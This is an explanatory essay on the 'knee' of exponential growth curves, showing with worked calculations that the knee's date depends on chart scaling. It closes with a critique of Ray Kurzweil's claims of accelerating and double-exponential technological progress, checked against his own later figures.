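# The "knee" of an exponential curve and the claim that technological progress turns explosive past a threshold

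## Exponential growth and what people mean by its knee

The knee of an exponential curve is the point where the curve seems to turn from flat to steep on a chart with ordinary axes. Technology forecasters use the word for a moment after which progress stops being gradual. A much-quoted version comes from *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He wrote that exponential growth starts out slowly, "but beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative".

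Whether that sentence is true depends on the kind of growth he has in mind. Some growth formulas include a date at which the quantity goes to infinity or its growth starts to slow, while others have no such date. It also depends on what "knee" refers to, because people have used the word for bends in opposite directions.

### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every unit of time, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Linear growth follows the formula a + bt, where t is time, and exponential growth follows N₀ × 2^(t/D), where N₀ is the starting value and D is the doubling time.

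Few things can grow exponentially forever. In the nineteenth century, the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling as resources run short. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes it in a form equivalent to K / (1 + 2^((h − t)/D)), where K is the ceiling, h is the date at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and D is the doubling time at the start.

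Hyperbolic growth follows the formula C / (s − t), where C is a constant and t is the date. As t approaches s, the denominator shrinks to zero and the quantity goes to infinity. The date s is called the asymptote date, or finite-time singularity.

Linear, exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth differ in how the speed of growth depends on the size already reached. Under linear growth, the speed does not depend on size. Under exponential growth, it is proportional to size, so a population twice as large adds twice as many people a year. Logistic growth multiplies that speed by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. Under hyperbolic growth, the speed is proportional to the square of the size, so a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) covers models in which speed is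 proportional to size raised to some power. In these models, a power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1, including the square, makes the size reach infinity at a finite date.

All four curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every unit of time, the hyperbola has a vertical asymptote at time 8, and the logistic curve approaches a ceiling of 17.

| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
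|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 / (8 − t) | 1 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| Logistic | 17 / (1 + 2^(4 − t)) | 1 | 1.89 | 3.40 | 5.67 | 8.50 | 11.33 | 13.60 | 15.11 | 16 |

The hyperbola is the slowest of the four for most of the table. It doesn't catch up with the linear row until t = 7, and it overtakes the exponential at about t = 7.97, just before it goes to infinity. So a quantity can grow hyperbolically and still look unimpressive for nearly all of its history.

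The exponential row doubles in every column. This follows from the formula: the value at t + D divided by the value at t is 2^((t + D)/D) / 2^(t/D), which comes to 2 whatever t is. The date drops out. A quantity that grows by 7% a year therefore doubles in about ten years, whether it starts from a thousand or from a billion. (The usual shortcut, the "rule of 70", is to divide 70 by the percentage rate.)

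A hyperbola's doubling time depends on the date. C / (s − t) doubles when the time left before the asymptote date halves, so the doubling time at any date is half the time that remains. In the table, the first doubling takes 4 units, the next 2, the next 1, and the one after that half a unit. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 8 units, since 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on add up to 8. One fitted hyperbola in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) has a doubling time of 540 years at the year 1000. Its asymptote was then 1,080 years away, and a century later its doubling time would have been 490 years.

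That paper argues that nobody should ever quote a doubling time for growth that is not exponential, and compares doing so to calling the cuttlefish, which changes colour, a green animal. This seems too strict. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) argues more mildly that anyone who describes such growth by its doubling time must show how the doubling time changes. A doubling time is useful information when it is given with a date, but it is a mistake to project it forward as though it were fixed.

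Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so doubling times shrink towards zero. Two kinds are hyperbolic growth and double exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, while double exponential growth stays finite at every date. Kurzweil claims in his chapter that technology in general grows exponentially and that parts of it grow double exponentially. Neither formula reaches infinity at any date.

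### How to read a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 10 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and every doubling takes up the same height.

On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, exponential growth is a straight line, because it rises by one doubling in each doubling time. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth flattens, since each doubling takes longer than the one before. A logistic curve starts out nearly straight and then flattens towards its ceiling, while a hyperbola steepens towards vertical at its asymptote date. If a straight line abruptly changes slope at some date, this kink is in the data itself, because the percentage growth rate changed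 then.

Yakovenko plots estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE onwards on a logarithmic axis. Up to about 3000 BCE the points lie close to a straight line, whose slope implies a doubling about every 1,900 years. After that they climb above it. He calculates that if the early rate had continued, the world would now hold around 0.2 billion people instead of about 8 billion. On an ordinary axis that runs up to 8 billion, the early millennia would lie almost flat along the bottom, and a reader could not tell whether growth in them was exponential.

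An upward bend on a logarithmic axis shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not which kind of faster growth it is. Yakovenko also checks for hyperbolic growth by plotting one divided by the quantity. For the hyperbolic row of the table, this gives 8/8, 7/8, 6/8 and so on, a straight line that falls to zero at the asymptote date.

Logarithmic axes can mislead too. They make big differences look small, since the gap between one billion and two billion is drawn the same height as the gap between 1 and 2. A straight line also indicates exponential growth, with its constant doubling time, only if the time axis is linear. Kurzweil (2006) made this point in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replying to the author Kevin Kelly, who had cited another writer's extension of one of Kurzweil's charts. Both axes of that chart were logarithmic, and Kurzweil called the extension "utterly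 invalid".

### Where the word comes from

By the 1910s, electrical engineers were writing about the "knee" of a curve, meaning a bend in something they had measured. A standard example is the saturation curve of a generator, which plots its voltage against the current that magnetises its iron. Steinmetz Decoded's *Apparatus Section 9*, an online copy of a textbook passage by Charles Proteus Steinmetz, describes a straight part, then "a bend or knee", then a saturated part. Voltage rises in proportion to current up to the knee, after which extra current adds little voltage because the iron can hardly be magnetised further.

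Engineers still use the word this way. *PyelogP* (2026) presents a program for testing clay and defines a knee as a region where the rate of change "shifts from one regime to another". Clay compresses only slightly until the pressure on it exceeds the greatest it has carried before, and then it compresses much more readily. The program looks for that change by rescaling the measured curve to fit a square and picking the point farthest from the diagonal. On a clay from Wallaceburg, this point is close to the point of maximum curvature, where the curve bends most sharply. On a silty clay from the Beaufort Sea, the two are far apart, so the choice of definition matters even where there is a physical change to find.

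In optimisation, the study of how to make the best choice under constraints, people came to use the knee to decide when to stop spending. Clayton Thomas and Bob Sheldon, in *The ‘knee of a curve’* (1999), discuss military planners who plot what a system can do against what it costs. Beyond the knee, the curve flattens and additional money buys less and less. Fok and Ye (2024), in *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data*, describe the same kind of point in computing, after which adding resources no longer improves performance by much.

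The idea of a knee is easier to understand than to define. Thomas and Sheldon found it ambiguous for cost curves in general. They offered two mathematical definitions, one based on maximum curvature and the other on the area between the curve and its upper bound, and concluded that a knee is a useful clue but not conclusive by itself. Much of the later work defines the knee as the point of maximum curvature, though according to *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022), there is still no established, well-defined notion of a knee.

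Forecasters use "knee" for the point where a growth curve turns from flat to steep and the gains are supposed to begin, while the planners use it for the point where a steep curve flattens and the gains run out. Some software distinguishes the two shapes. For example, pyckmeans, a package for sorting data into clusters, looks for "knees" in curves that bulge upwards and "elbows" in curves that sag. By that usage, the bend people see in an exponential is an elbow.

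Other fields also use "knee" for a bend from flat to steep. People who plan the capacity of computer systems use it for the bend in the curve that relates waiting time to how busy a machine is. Ley (2009) recalls a conference talk whose speaker advised running systems around this knee. When Ley asked him to define it and say how to calculate it, there was silence, then some vague discussion.

The curve in that talk, for a single server with jobs arriving at random, is a hyperbola. If the server is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average job takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as it would on an idle machine. That is twice as long at 50% busy, four times as long at 75%, and eight times as long at 87.5%, as shown in the hyperbolic row of the table. The curve has no corner to call a knee, but the average time grows without limit as the server approaches 100% busy, so a manager has a sound reason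 to stay well below that level.

An exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, so it has no transition between two regimes. The bend that readers see in it shifts when the scale of the axes changes. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil defines the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", which does not rely on the curve's geometry. This definition depends partly on the observer, so dating the knee requires specifying who is noticing and how large the trend must be before they do.

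### Inflection points

Writers sometimes call the supposed take-off an inflection point. In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way. For growth, that means the amount gained per unit of time stops rising and begins to fall, or the reverse.

The logistic curve has an inflection point at half its ceiling, where growth in absolute terms is fastest and starts to slow. In the table, the gains from one column to the next are 0.89, 1.51, 2.27 and 2.83 up to t = 4, then 2.83, 2.27, 1.51 and 0.89. Rescaling the axes does not change the date of this point, but a point where growth starts to slow is close to the opposite of a take-off.

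An exponential curve bends upwards throughout, so it has no inflection point. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) reproduces a comment in which the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson says that an exponential has "no knee or inflection point" and that this is easier to see on logarithmic paper.

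## How the knee moves when the axes change

An exponential drawn on ordinary axes shows a bend, and its position on the page can be calculated. The bend is always sharpest where the curve reaches a particular angle, but the date at which that happens depends on the shape of the chart and the period it covers.

### Where the drawn curve bends most

Curvature measures how much a curve changes direction per unit of length. A straight line has none, and a small circle has more than a large one. If a curve has height y at horizontal position x, its curvature is y″ / (1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Here x and y are distances measured on the page, for example in centimetres, rather than in the units on the axes.

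An exponential curve drawn on a page has the form y = a × e^(cx), where c is its proportional growth rate per centimetre along the x-axis. Its slope, s, is c times its height. The slope grows at the same percentage rate as the height, so the second derivative, y″, is c times the slope. The curvature is therefore cs / (1 + s²)^(3/2).

The curve hardly turns at the left of the chart, where s is close to zero and the curve is almost flat, or at the right, where s is very large and the curve points almost straight up. Curvature peaks in between. Its derivative with respect to s is c(1 − 2s²) / (1 + s²)^(5/2), which is zero when s² = ½. So the sharpest bend comes where the slope on the page is 1/√2, or about 0.71, an angle of about 35 degrees.

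This angle is the same for every exponential on every chart, whatever the constant c, but c does affect the date of the knee. Suppose someone redraws a chart on the same sheet with a vertical axis that covers twice the range. This halves the curve's height and slope at every date, so the curve needs one more doubling to reach 35 degrees, and the knee comes one doubling time later. Stretching the chart to twice its width has the same effect, since that also halves the slopes.

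The knee's position also depends on the period shown. A quantity that starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year reaches 2^W in year W. On a square chart with a horizontal axis from year 0 to year W and a vertical axis from 0 to 2^W, the curve's slope on the page is W × ln 2 times its height, measured as a share of the chart's height. The knee, where the slope is 1/√2, is at a share of about 1.02/W, which is 10% of the way up a ten-year chart and 2.6% of the way up a forty-year one.

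| Last year on the chart | Date of the sharpest bend | Value at that date | Doublings left before the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 104 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.7 | about 53,500 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 34.7 | about 28 billion | 5.3 |

The knee stays within a few doublings of the chart's right-hand edge. Making the charted period twice as long moves the knee only one doubling further from that edge, so even on a chart with a thousand doublings, the knee would be about ten doublings from the end.

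Someone who charted this growth as it happened would conclude in year 10 that the take-off had come in year 6.7, and in year 20 that it had come in year 15.7. On later charts, the earlier knees are too small to see. If the forty-year chart were a metre tall, the curve at year 15.7 would be about 50 nanometres above the axis, much less than the thickness of the line. A forecaster in year 10 could also put the knee at the present day just by extending the chart to about year 13.75.

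The knee moves with the axes because rescaling an exponential vertically is equivalent to shifting it in time. Since 2 × 2^t = 2^(t+1), doubling the curve's height gives the same picture as sliding it one doubling time to the left. All segments of equal duration therefore have the same shape once scaled to the same height, so nobody can identify a special date from the curve without using something else, such as the proportions of the chart or the last year of the data.

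People who compute the knee from the numbers instead of reading it off a graph have the same problem with units. If one year and one item each count as one unit, the sharpest bend of 2^t is at year 0.03. Counting the items in thousands moves it to year 10. Counting single items but measuring time in months moves it to year 3.6.

### Rules for finding a knee

Curvature is hard to estimate from noisy data, so programmers often use distances instead. Kneedle, an algorithm that Ville Satopaa and colleagues published in 2011, looks for the point farthest from the straight line joining the curve's two ends. *cal_knee_point*, a function for the statistics language R, applies the same rule to a curve described in its documentation as "exponential-like".

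The curve is farthest from the straight line between its ends where it runs parallel to that line. On the square charts above, the line rises at 45 degrees, so the curve's slope at that point is 1. The slope at the sharpest bend is 1/√2, so the curve reaches the farthest point half a doubling time after the bend. The rule therefore puts the knee at about year 7.2 on the ten-year chart, 16.2 on the twenty-year chart and 35.2 on the forty-year chart.

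One rule places the knee at the point on the curve farthest from a straight line between the first and last data points. Stretching the graph or changing the units doesn't change the date of that point, because the curve and the line tilt together. But the date does depend on where the data end, because the line ends there too. The rule finds the date when the quantity is growing at its average speed for the whole period, in items per year. For an exponential, the last few doublings dominate that average.

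Under a looser rule, the date of the take-off still depends on the chart. If a reader notices the curve once it has risen to 1% of the chart's height, which happens 6.6 doublings before it reaches the top, they would date the take-off to about year 3.4, 13.4 or 33.4 on the three charts.

Worthing and Geffner raised this objection in 1943, in the preface to *Treatment of Experimental Data*, where they criticised people who attached significance to a knee when its location was "a function of the chosen coordinate scales". The objection applies directly to Thomas and Sheldon's maximum-curvature definition in *The ‘knee of a curve’*. Their area-based definition needs an upper bound, and an exponential has none, so whoever draws the chart must choose one.

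Ley drew the queueing curve twice with different vertical scales, and the knee seemed to be at around 70% busy on one chart and above 90% on the other. Calculation gives similar results. On a square chart, the curve 1/(1 − u) bends most at 68% busy if the vertical axis runs from zero to ten times the idle response time, and at 90% if it runs to a hundred times. The asymptote is at 100% on both charts.

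Ley then collected ten definitions of the knee from colleagues, textbooks and other sources. Several put it at around 50%. Two could produce the traditional 70%, but only with an arbitrary standard. One of these places the knee where the curve stops being roughly straight. A line fits the curve up to 69% busy if the required R-squared (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) is 0.9, but only up to 57% if it is 0.95.

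The same problem affects research on vegetation. Jin (2026), in *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology*, examines ways to date the start of the growing season from satellite measurements of greenness, which rise roughly along a logistic curve. One method uses the point where curvature increases fastest. Jin points out that curvature "assigns a metric to both axes", so the analyst has to decide how much greenness counts as the same length as a day. Under three such choices, the method dates the start of the season to when greenness is 9.2%, 8.7% or 2.9% of the way to its ceiling. At the growth rate Jin uses in simulations, the first and last are about 15 days apart.

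Jin also describes an alternative based on the third derivative of the curve. Stretching the axes does not change the dates of that derivative's peaks. The method works on a logistic curve because growth there speeds up and then slows down. Every derivative of an exponential is a multiple of the same exponential and has no peak, so the method gives no date for an exponential.

A bend can have a real location when both axes measure the same kind of quantity. Some loudspeaker horns have a radius that grows exponentially along their length. Radius and length are both distances, so the point where the wall bends most is a physical place on the horn. A slope can also be meaningful when both axes are in money. On a plot of savings against spending, the slope passes 1 where an extra dollar spent saves exactly one dollar. Computing power and time have no common unit, so no fact determines how many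 calculations per second should take up the same length on a graph as one year.

### How people read growth charts

People may find the knee convincing partly because they expect growth to be linear. The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is known as exponential growth bias (*Intuition and exponential growth*). In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the total number of known coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses lay close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7% on average.

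Someone who expects a straight line will see the actual values stay below it for a while, then catch up and quickly pass it. That could easily feel like a change in the process, even though the doubling time has stayed the same. The date of the surprise would depend on which line the person expected.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a logarithmic axis helps readers in practice. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* suggests that it should, since it lets a reader simply extend a straight line. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the results conflicted because some experiments had people describe a chart and others had them predict what came next.

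To test this, they recruited 99 students in Vilnius and kept 95 after excluding four who had finished too quickly. About half studied foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw one chart of invented daily case numbers for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, with either a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis. Spain and the Czech Republic had large outbreaks, with Spain's coming earlier, and Finland had a small one. Everyone answered the same five questions, four of which were multiple choice.

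| Question | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two intervals did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students who saw the logarithmic chart did much worse at describing the data. On the first question, many read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when the right answer was 300. On the second, 52% treated the scale as linear, mistaking equal distances on the page for equal increases in cases.

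The linear chart was worse for prediction. The Czech outbreak had started later than Spain's, so its curve was still low and looked more like Finland's. Two in five students who saw that chart picked the wrong country, in effect because the Czech curve had not yet reached its visible bend. On the fifth question, students guessed too low a number of Czech cases on day 10 from the linear chart and too high a number from the logarithmic one.

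The computer scientists did no better than the linguists on any of this. A short lesson on reading the charts reduced the errors, and the computer scientists gained more from it. The study used one invented dataset and students from a single city, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other readers. But the difference between the tasks is large and fits an earlier result that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite, in which changing the range of the vertical axis altered people's predictions from linear charts but not from logarithmic ones. Some disagreement remains, since they also cite an experiment in which logarithmic charts made both description and prediction harder.

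Other research in their review found that people underestimate exponential growth less when a scenario gives a doubling time instead of a growth rate. Another advantage of a doubling time is that it doesn't depend on a chart.

### What survives a redrawing

Switching to a logarithmic axis alters a chart more than stretching an axis does, because it changes the relative size of the steps. The legitimate changes depend on what the axis measures. In *Measurement Scales and Optimization in Economics*, Katzner sorts scales by the changes they permit. A ratio scale, such as weight, permits only a change of unit. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also permits a new zero. An ordinal scale permits any rescaling that keeps the order of the values, because only their order has meaning.

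Many measures of technology have no agreed unit, so a turning point is most convincing if its date stays the same when the vertical axis is rescaled by any strictly increasing function with no corners or flat spots. The last column of the table shows the results of this test.

| Feature of the curve | New units or stretched axes | Longer or shorter period | Logarithmic axis or other smooth rescaling |
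|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend | Moves | Moves | Moves or disappears |
| Point farthest from the line between the ends | Stays | Moves | Moves or disappears |
| Convexity (bending upwards) | Stays | Stays | Can change |
| Inflection point | Stays | Stays | Can move, appear or disappear |
| Kink | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Asymptote date | Stays | Stays | Stays if infinity on one measure means infinity on the other |
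| Crossing of a reference level | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Change in the underlying equation | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Convexity fails as a test because it depends on how the vertical axis spaces the values. An exponential bends upwards on an ordinary axis, is straight on a logarithmic one, and bends downwards if someone takes the logarithm twice. Any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line if the axis spaces the levels by the dates when the curve reached them. So a claim that progress is accelerating needs to specify the measure.

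Inflection points also depend on the choice of axes. On a logarithmic vertical axis, a logistic curve flattens from beginning to end, so it has no inflection point. The inflection point also disappears if the vertical axis shows the level reached divided by the amount remaining below the ceiling, because this turns the logistic curve into an exponential.

An abrupt change in growth rate produces a kink that remains when the axes change. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years until 2020 and every year from then on. Its slope just after the change is twice its slope just before, on both an ordinary and a logarithmic axis, because a smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes on both sides of the point by the same factor. If growth speeds up gradually over several years, the curve has no kink, and whether it bends upwards at all depends on the axis. Real data are also noisy, and a test that fits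 two straight lines to them assumes that the trend would otherwise have been straight on that axis.

Relabelling the levels of a quantity does not move its asymptote date, because it does not change how long the quantity takes to pass through them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calculates the date by adding up these times. If a quantity A grows at speed f(A), a small step dA takes a time of dA / f(A). The total time from the starting value A₀ to infinity is therefore the integral of 1 / f(A) from A₀ upwards, and growth has an asymptote date if this integral is finite.

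The hyperbola A = 8 / (8 − t) grows at speed A²/8. The integral of 1/speed from A = 1 to infinity is 8, which matches the date of the curve's asymptote. For an exponential, the same integral is infinite. Ord shows that it is also infinite for growth at speed A × log A, which is double exponential.

The condition in the table matters when one of the measures has a ceiling. If a quantity goes to infinity in 2050, so does its logarithm, but a score out of 100 based on that quantity would approach a value no higher than 100. Conversely, a market share that rises from zero by ten percentage points a year reaches 100% after ten years, and the ratio of that share to the rest of the market goes to infinity at the same moment, although the share itself is still finite. Even where the condition holds, the date is a property of the formula. Ord is not sure that anyone in his field expects the infinity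 to happen, and says that researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before then.

The date on which a curve crosses a reference level, such as the date mobile phones came to outnumber people, stays the same when someone changes the axis, because the level moves with the curve. The level has to come from outside the chart, since "10% of the highest value shown" would change with the period plotted. A crossing is not evidence of a change in growth, which may carry on exactly as before, so it matters only if the level itself is important.

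The date when a curve crosses a level is only as precise as the level and the measurements. On an exponential, an error of a factor of 2 in the level moves the date by one doubling time, and an error of a factor of 1,000 moves it by about ten doubling times. For small errors on any curve, the error in the date is roughly the measurement error divided by the slope. Jin calculates that on a logistic curve, the date of reaching 10% of the ceiling is therefore 2.78 times as uncertain as the date of reaching 50%.

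The equation behind the growth can also change. An epidemic shrinks if each infected person passes the disease on to 0.9 others on average, and grows if the number is 1.1. The difference between shrinking and growing remains on any increasing scale. Even if growth only switches from one equation to another at a certain date, rescaling changes both equations but cannot make them the same. It can change whether the growth is called exponential or linear, since a number that grows exponentially grows linearly when measured in doublings.

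This kind of turning point is hard to establish from the curve alone. A gradual change from one equation to another may not be visible, and a single, more complicated equation can often fit the same curve. To show that the process changed, a forecaster needs evidence about its causes, such as a limit that stopped applying or a feedback loop that started.

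## Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the knee

Kurzweil bases his forecast on a feedback loop. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so each advance makes later ones come sooner. He called this the law of accelerating returns and applied it to biological evolution too. Companies also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, which speeds up its progress again.

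Kurzweil thinks people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume the pace of the last few years will continue. He illustrated the mistake with two charts of the number of computers on the internet. The internet seemed to explode suddenly in the mid-1990s on the chart with a linear axis, but the boom looked predictable when the same data was plotted on a logarithmic axis. So he knew that the apparent explosion depended on the axis, which fits his definition of the knee as the stage when a trend "becomes noticeable".

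In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that two trends were beginning to reach the knee. He thought the paradigm-shift rate, or how often people replace one basic technical approach with another, was doubling every decade, and the capacity of information technology about every year. He expected both to become explosive soon after the knee and to look almost vertical on a chart before 2050. He called this later period the "Singularity". He granted that growth rates would still be finite, and that history would seem to break only to people who had not merged with their machines.

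In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to around 2045. He calls "Singularity" a metaphor and says that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He now writes that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", almost two decades after he said the knee was arriving.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since more people may notice a trend as it grows. But redrawing the chart could also explain the change. Kurzweil says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power at the time of writing as it did in 2005, so a knee from 2005 would be too small to see on a linear chart that ended at the new level.

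### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. This follows from his assumption that the rate doubles every decade. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second brings 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth brings 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

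Using the rate at the end of each decade inflates the total. The rate at the start of each decade would give 10,230 years, and a smoothly rising rate would give about 14,800. The difference is minor, since Kurzweil claimed only that the figure was "on the order of" 20,000. His other figures seem to use the same method. He says a century of progress will take 25 years, which matches 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. With a smoothly rising rate, it would take about 30 years.

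Kurzweil also says that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 1,000 times as much progress as the twentieth. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he assumes, every century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the one before. Someone in 1900 could have used the same calculation to predict 20,000 years of progress at the 1900 rate, so it gives no reason to think that the present century is special.

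The same is true of some of his historical comparisons. Kurzweil writes that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. If progress has always doubled every decade, each decade brings as much as all earlier history combined, so people in any decade could make an even stronger claim.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess argues that another of these series quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven. If the time kept halving, the intervals of 14, 7, 3.5 and so on would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028, which is hyperbolic growth. If the rate instead doubles smoothly every decade, successive blocks of twenty years take about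 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. Kurzweil's series is therefore a reasonable approximation for its first two steps, but further halving would make the later intervals too short.

A more basic problem is that a "year of progress" makes sense only if progress comes in amounts that people can add up. Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by the time between paradigm shifts, so a year of progress is in effect a fixed number of shifts. Someone has to decide what counts as a shift, and the sum gives every shift the same weight, whether it is the wheel or the World Wide Web.

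A different unit can give a very different total. If progress is measured in doublings of computing power per dollar, and each doubling takes sixteen months, the twenty-first century would contain 75 doublings, or 7.5 per decade. At that constant rate, its hundred years would bring exactly a hundred years of progress. Doublings could be the better unit if each one improves people's lives by about the same amount, or the worse unit if the benefits grow in proportion to the number of calculations, but the exponential curve doesn't show which is true.

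### The double exponential

Kurzweil's claim that computing grows double exponentially is stronger than his claim about the knee, and easier to test. In the 2001 essay, he plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, measured as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. He found that the data curved upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

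Kurzweil explains the curve with a model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. In the model, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that people add to W at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially.

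He then adds spending on computers, which he assumes is also growing exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W, where c is the growth rate of spending. Knowledge now grows at a percentage rate of k × e^(ct), which itself rises exponentially, so the solution is a double exponential. If spending stopped growing, knowledge would return to ordinary exponential growth.

(The 2001 essay contains a slip here. The formula that Kurzweil calls a double exponential has t squared in the exponent when multiplied out, so its percentage growth rate rises only linearly. The appendix has the correct form.)

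Kurzweil also derives the double exponential in a second way in the appendix. He first considers equations such as dW/dt = W², which make knowledge infinite at a finite date. He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the data seemed to fit a double exponential.

Instead, he proposes that knowledge grows at speed W log W, by analogy with the value of a network. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because doubling the internet's size makes it more valuable to him, but not twice as valuable. He estimates that the value to each user is proportional to log n, and the total value to n log n.

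The appendix gives the equation dW/dt = W + W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the solution W = exp(e^t). That function actually solves dW/dt = W ln W. With the extra W term, the solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C is a constant, which is still a double exponential.

The argument from finite resources doesn't fully support this choice. A double exponential is finite on every date, but it eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. He accepted that physical limits would eventually matter, but expected this to happen only after this century.

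A double exponential doesn't have a real knee either. Its logarithm is roughly an ordinary exponential, so it appears to bend on a logarithmic axis just as an exponential does on a linear axis.

### Did doubling times keep shrinking?

Independent researchers have found that progress in computing sped up over the long run. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of information storage, transmission and processing, five of them with data going back to the nineteenth century. They used only record-setting technologies and rejected a constant doubling time for each measure.

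Nagy and colleagues could not determine which kind of faster growth had occurred. They compared a hyperbola, a double exponential, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a kink. A score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters favoured the kinked curve on five of the six measures. The double exponential came third, but the differences were too small for a clear ranking. The curves nearly coincided over the historical data but diverged widely when extended into the future.

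A single jump in the growth rate would mean something very different from steadily shrinking doubling times. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing became perhaps ten times as efficient in the century before the Second World War. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) calculates that performance grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every nineteen months. In his account, growth sped up sharply around the time of the war. Nagy and colleagues warn against treating the breaks in their own fitted trends as technological revolutions, because anyone who allows one change of trend has little reason to rule out more.

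Data from after 2001 are a fairer test of Kurzweil's formula because he didn't have them when he chose it. The formula gives the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second for $1,000 as 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11, so the doubling time halves about every 57 years. The table compares the doubling times the formula implies with those Kurzweil reported.

| Period | Doubling time Kurzweil reported | Doubling time from his 2001 formula |
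|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 2.0 years |
| About 2001 | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2023 | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

Kurzweil's last reported figure, from *The Singularity is Nearer*, is that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. This agrees with his 11,200-fold increase if that increase covers the eighteen years to 2023, the last year on his chart. The 2001 formula predicts about a 220,000-fold increase over the same period. By his own figures, then, doubling times did not keep shrinking. They seem to have lengthened slightly, although the reported figure for 2001 was a round number.

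*Halfway to the Singularity*, from the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, also compares the forecast with Kurzweil's later data. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. The newsletter puts the actual figure about 100 times lower.

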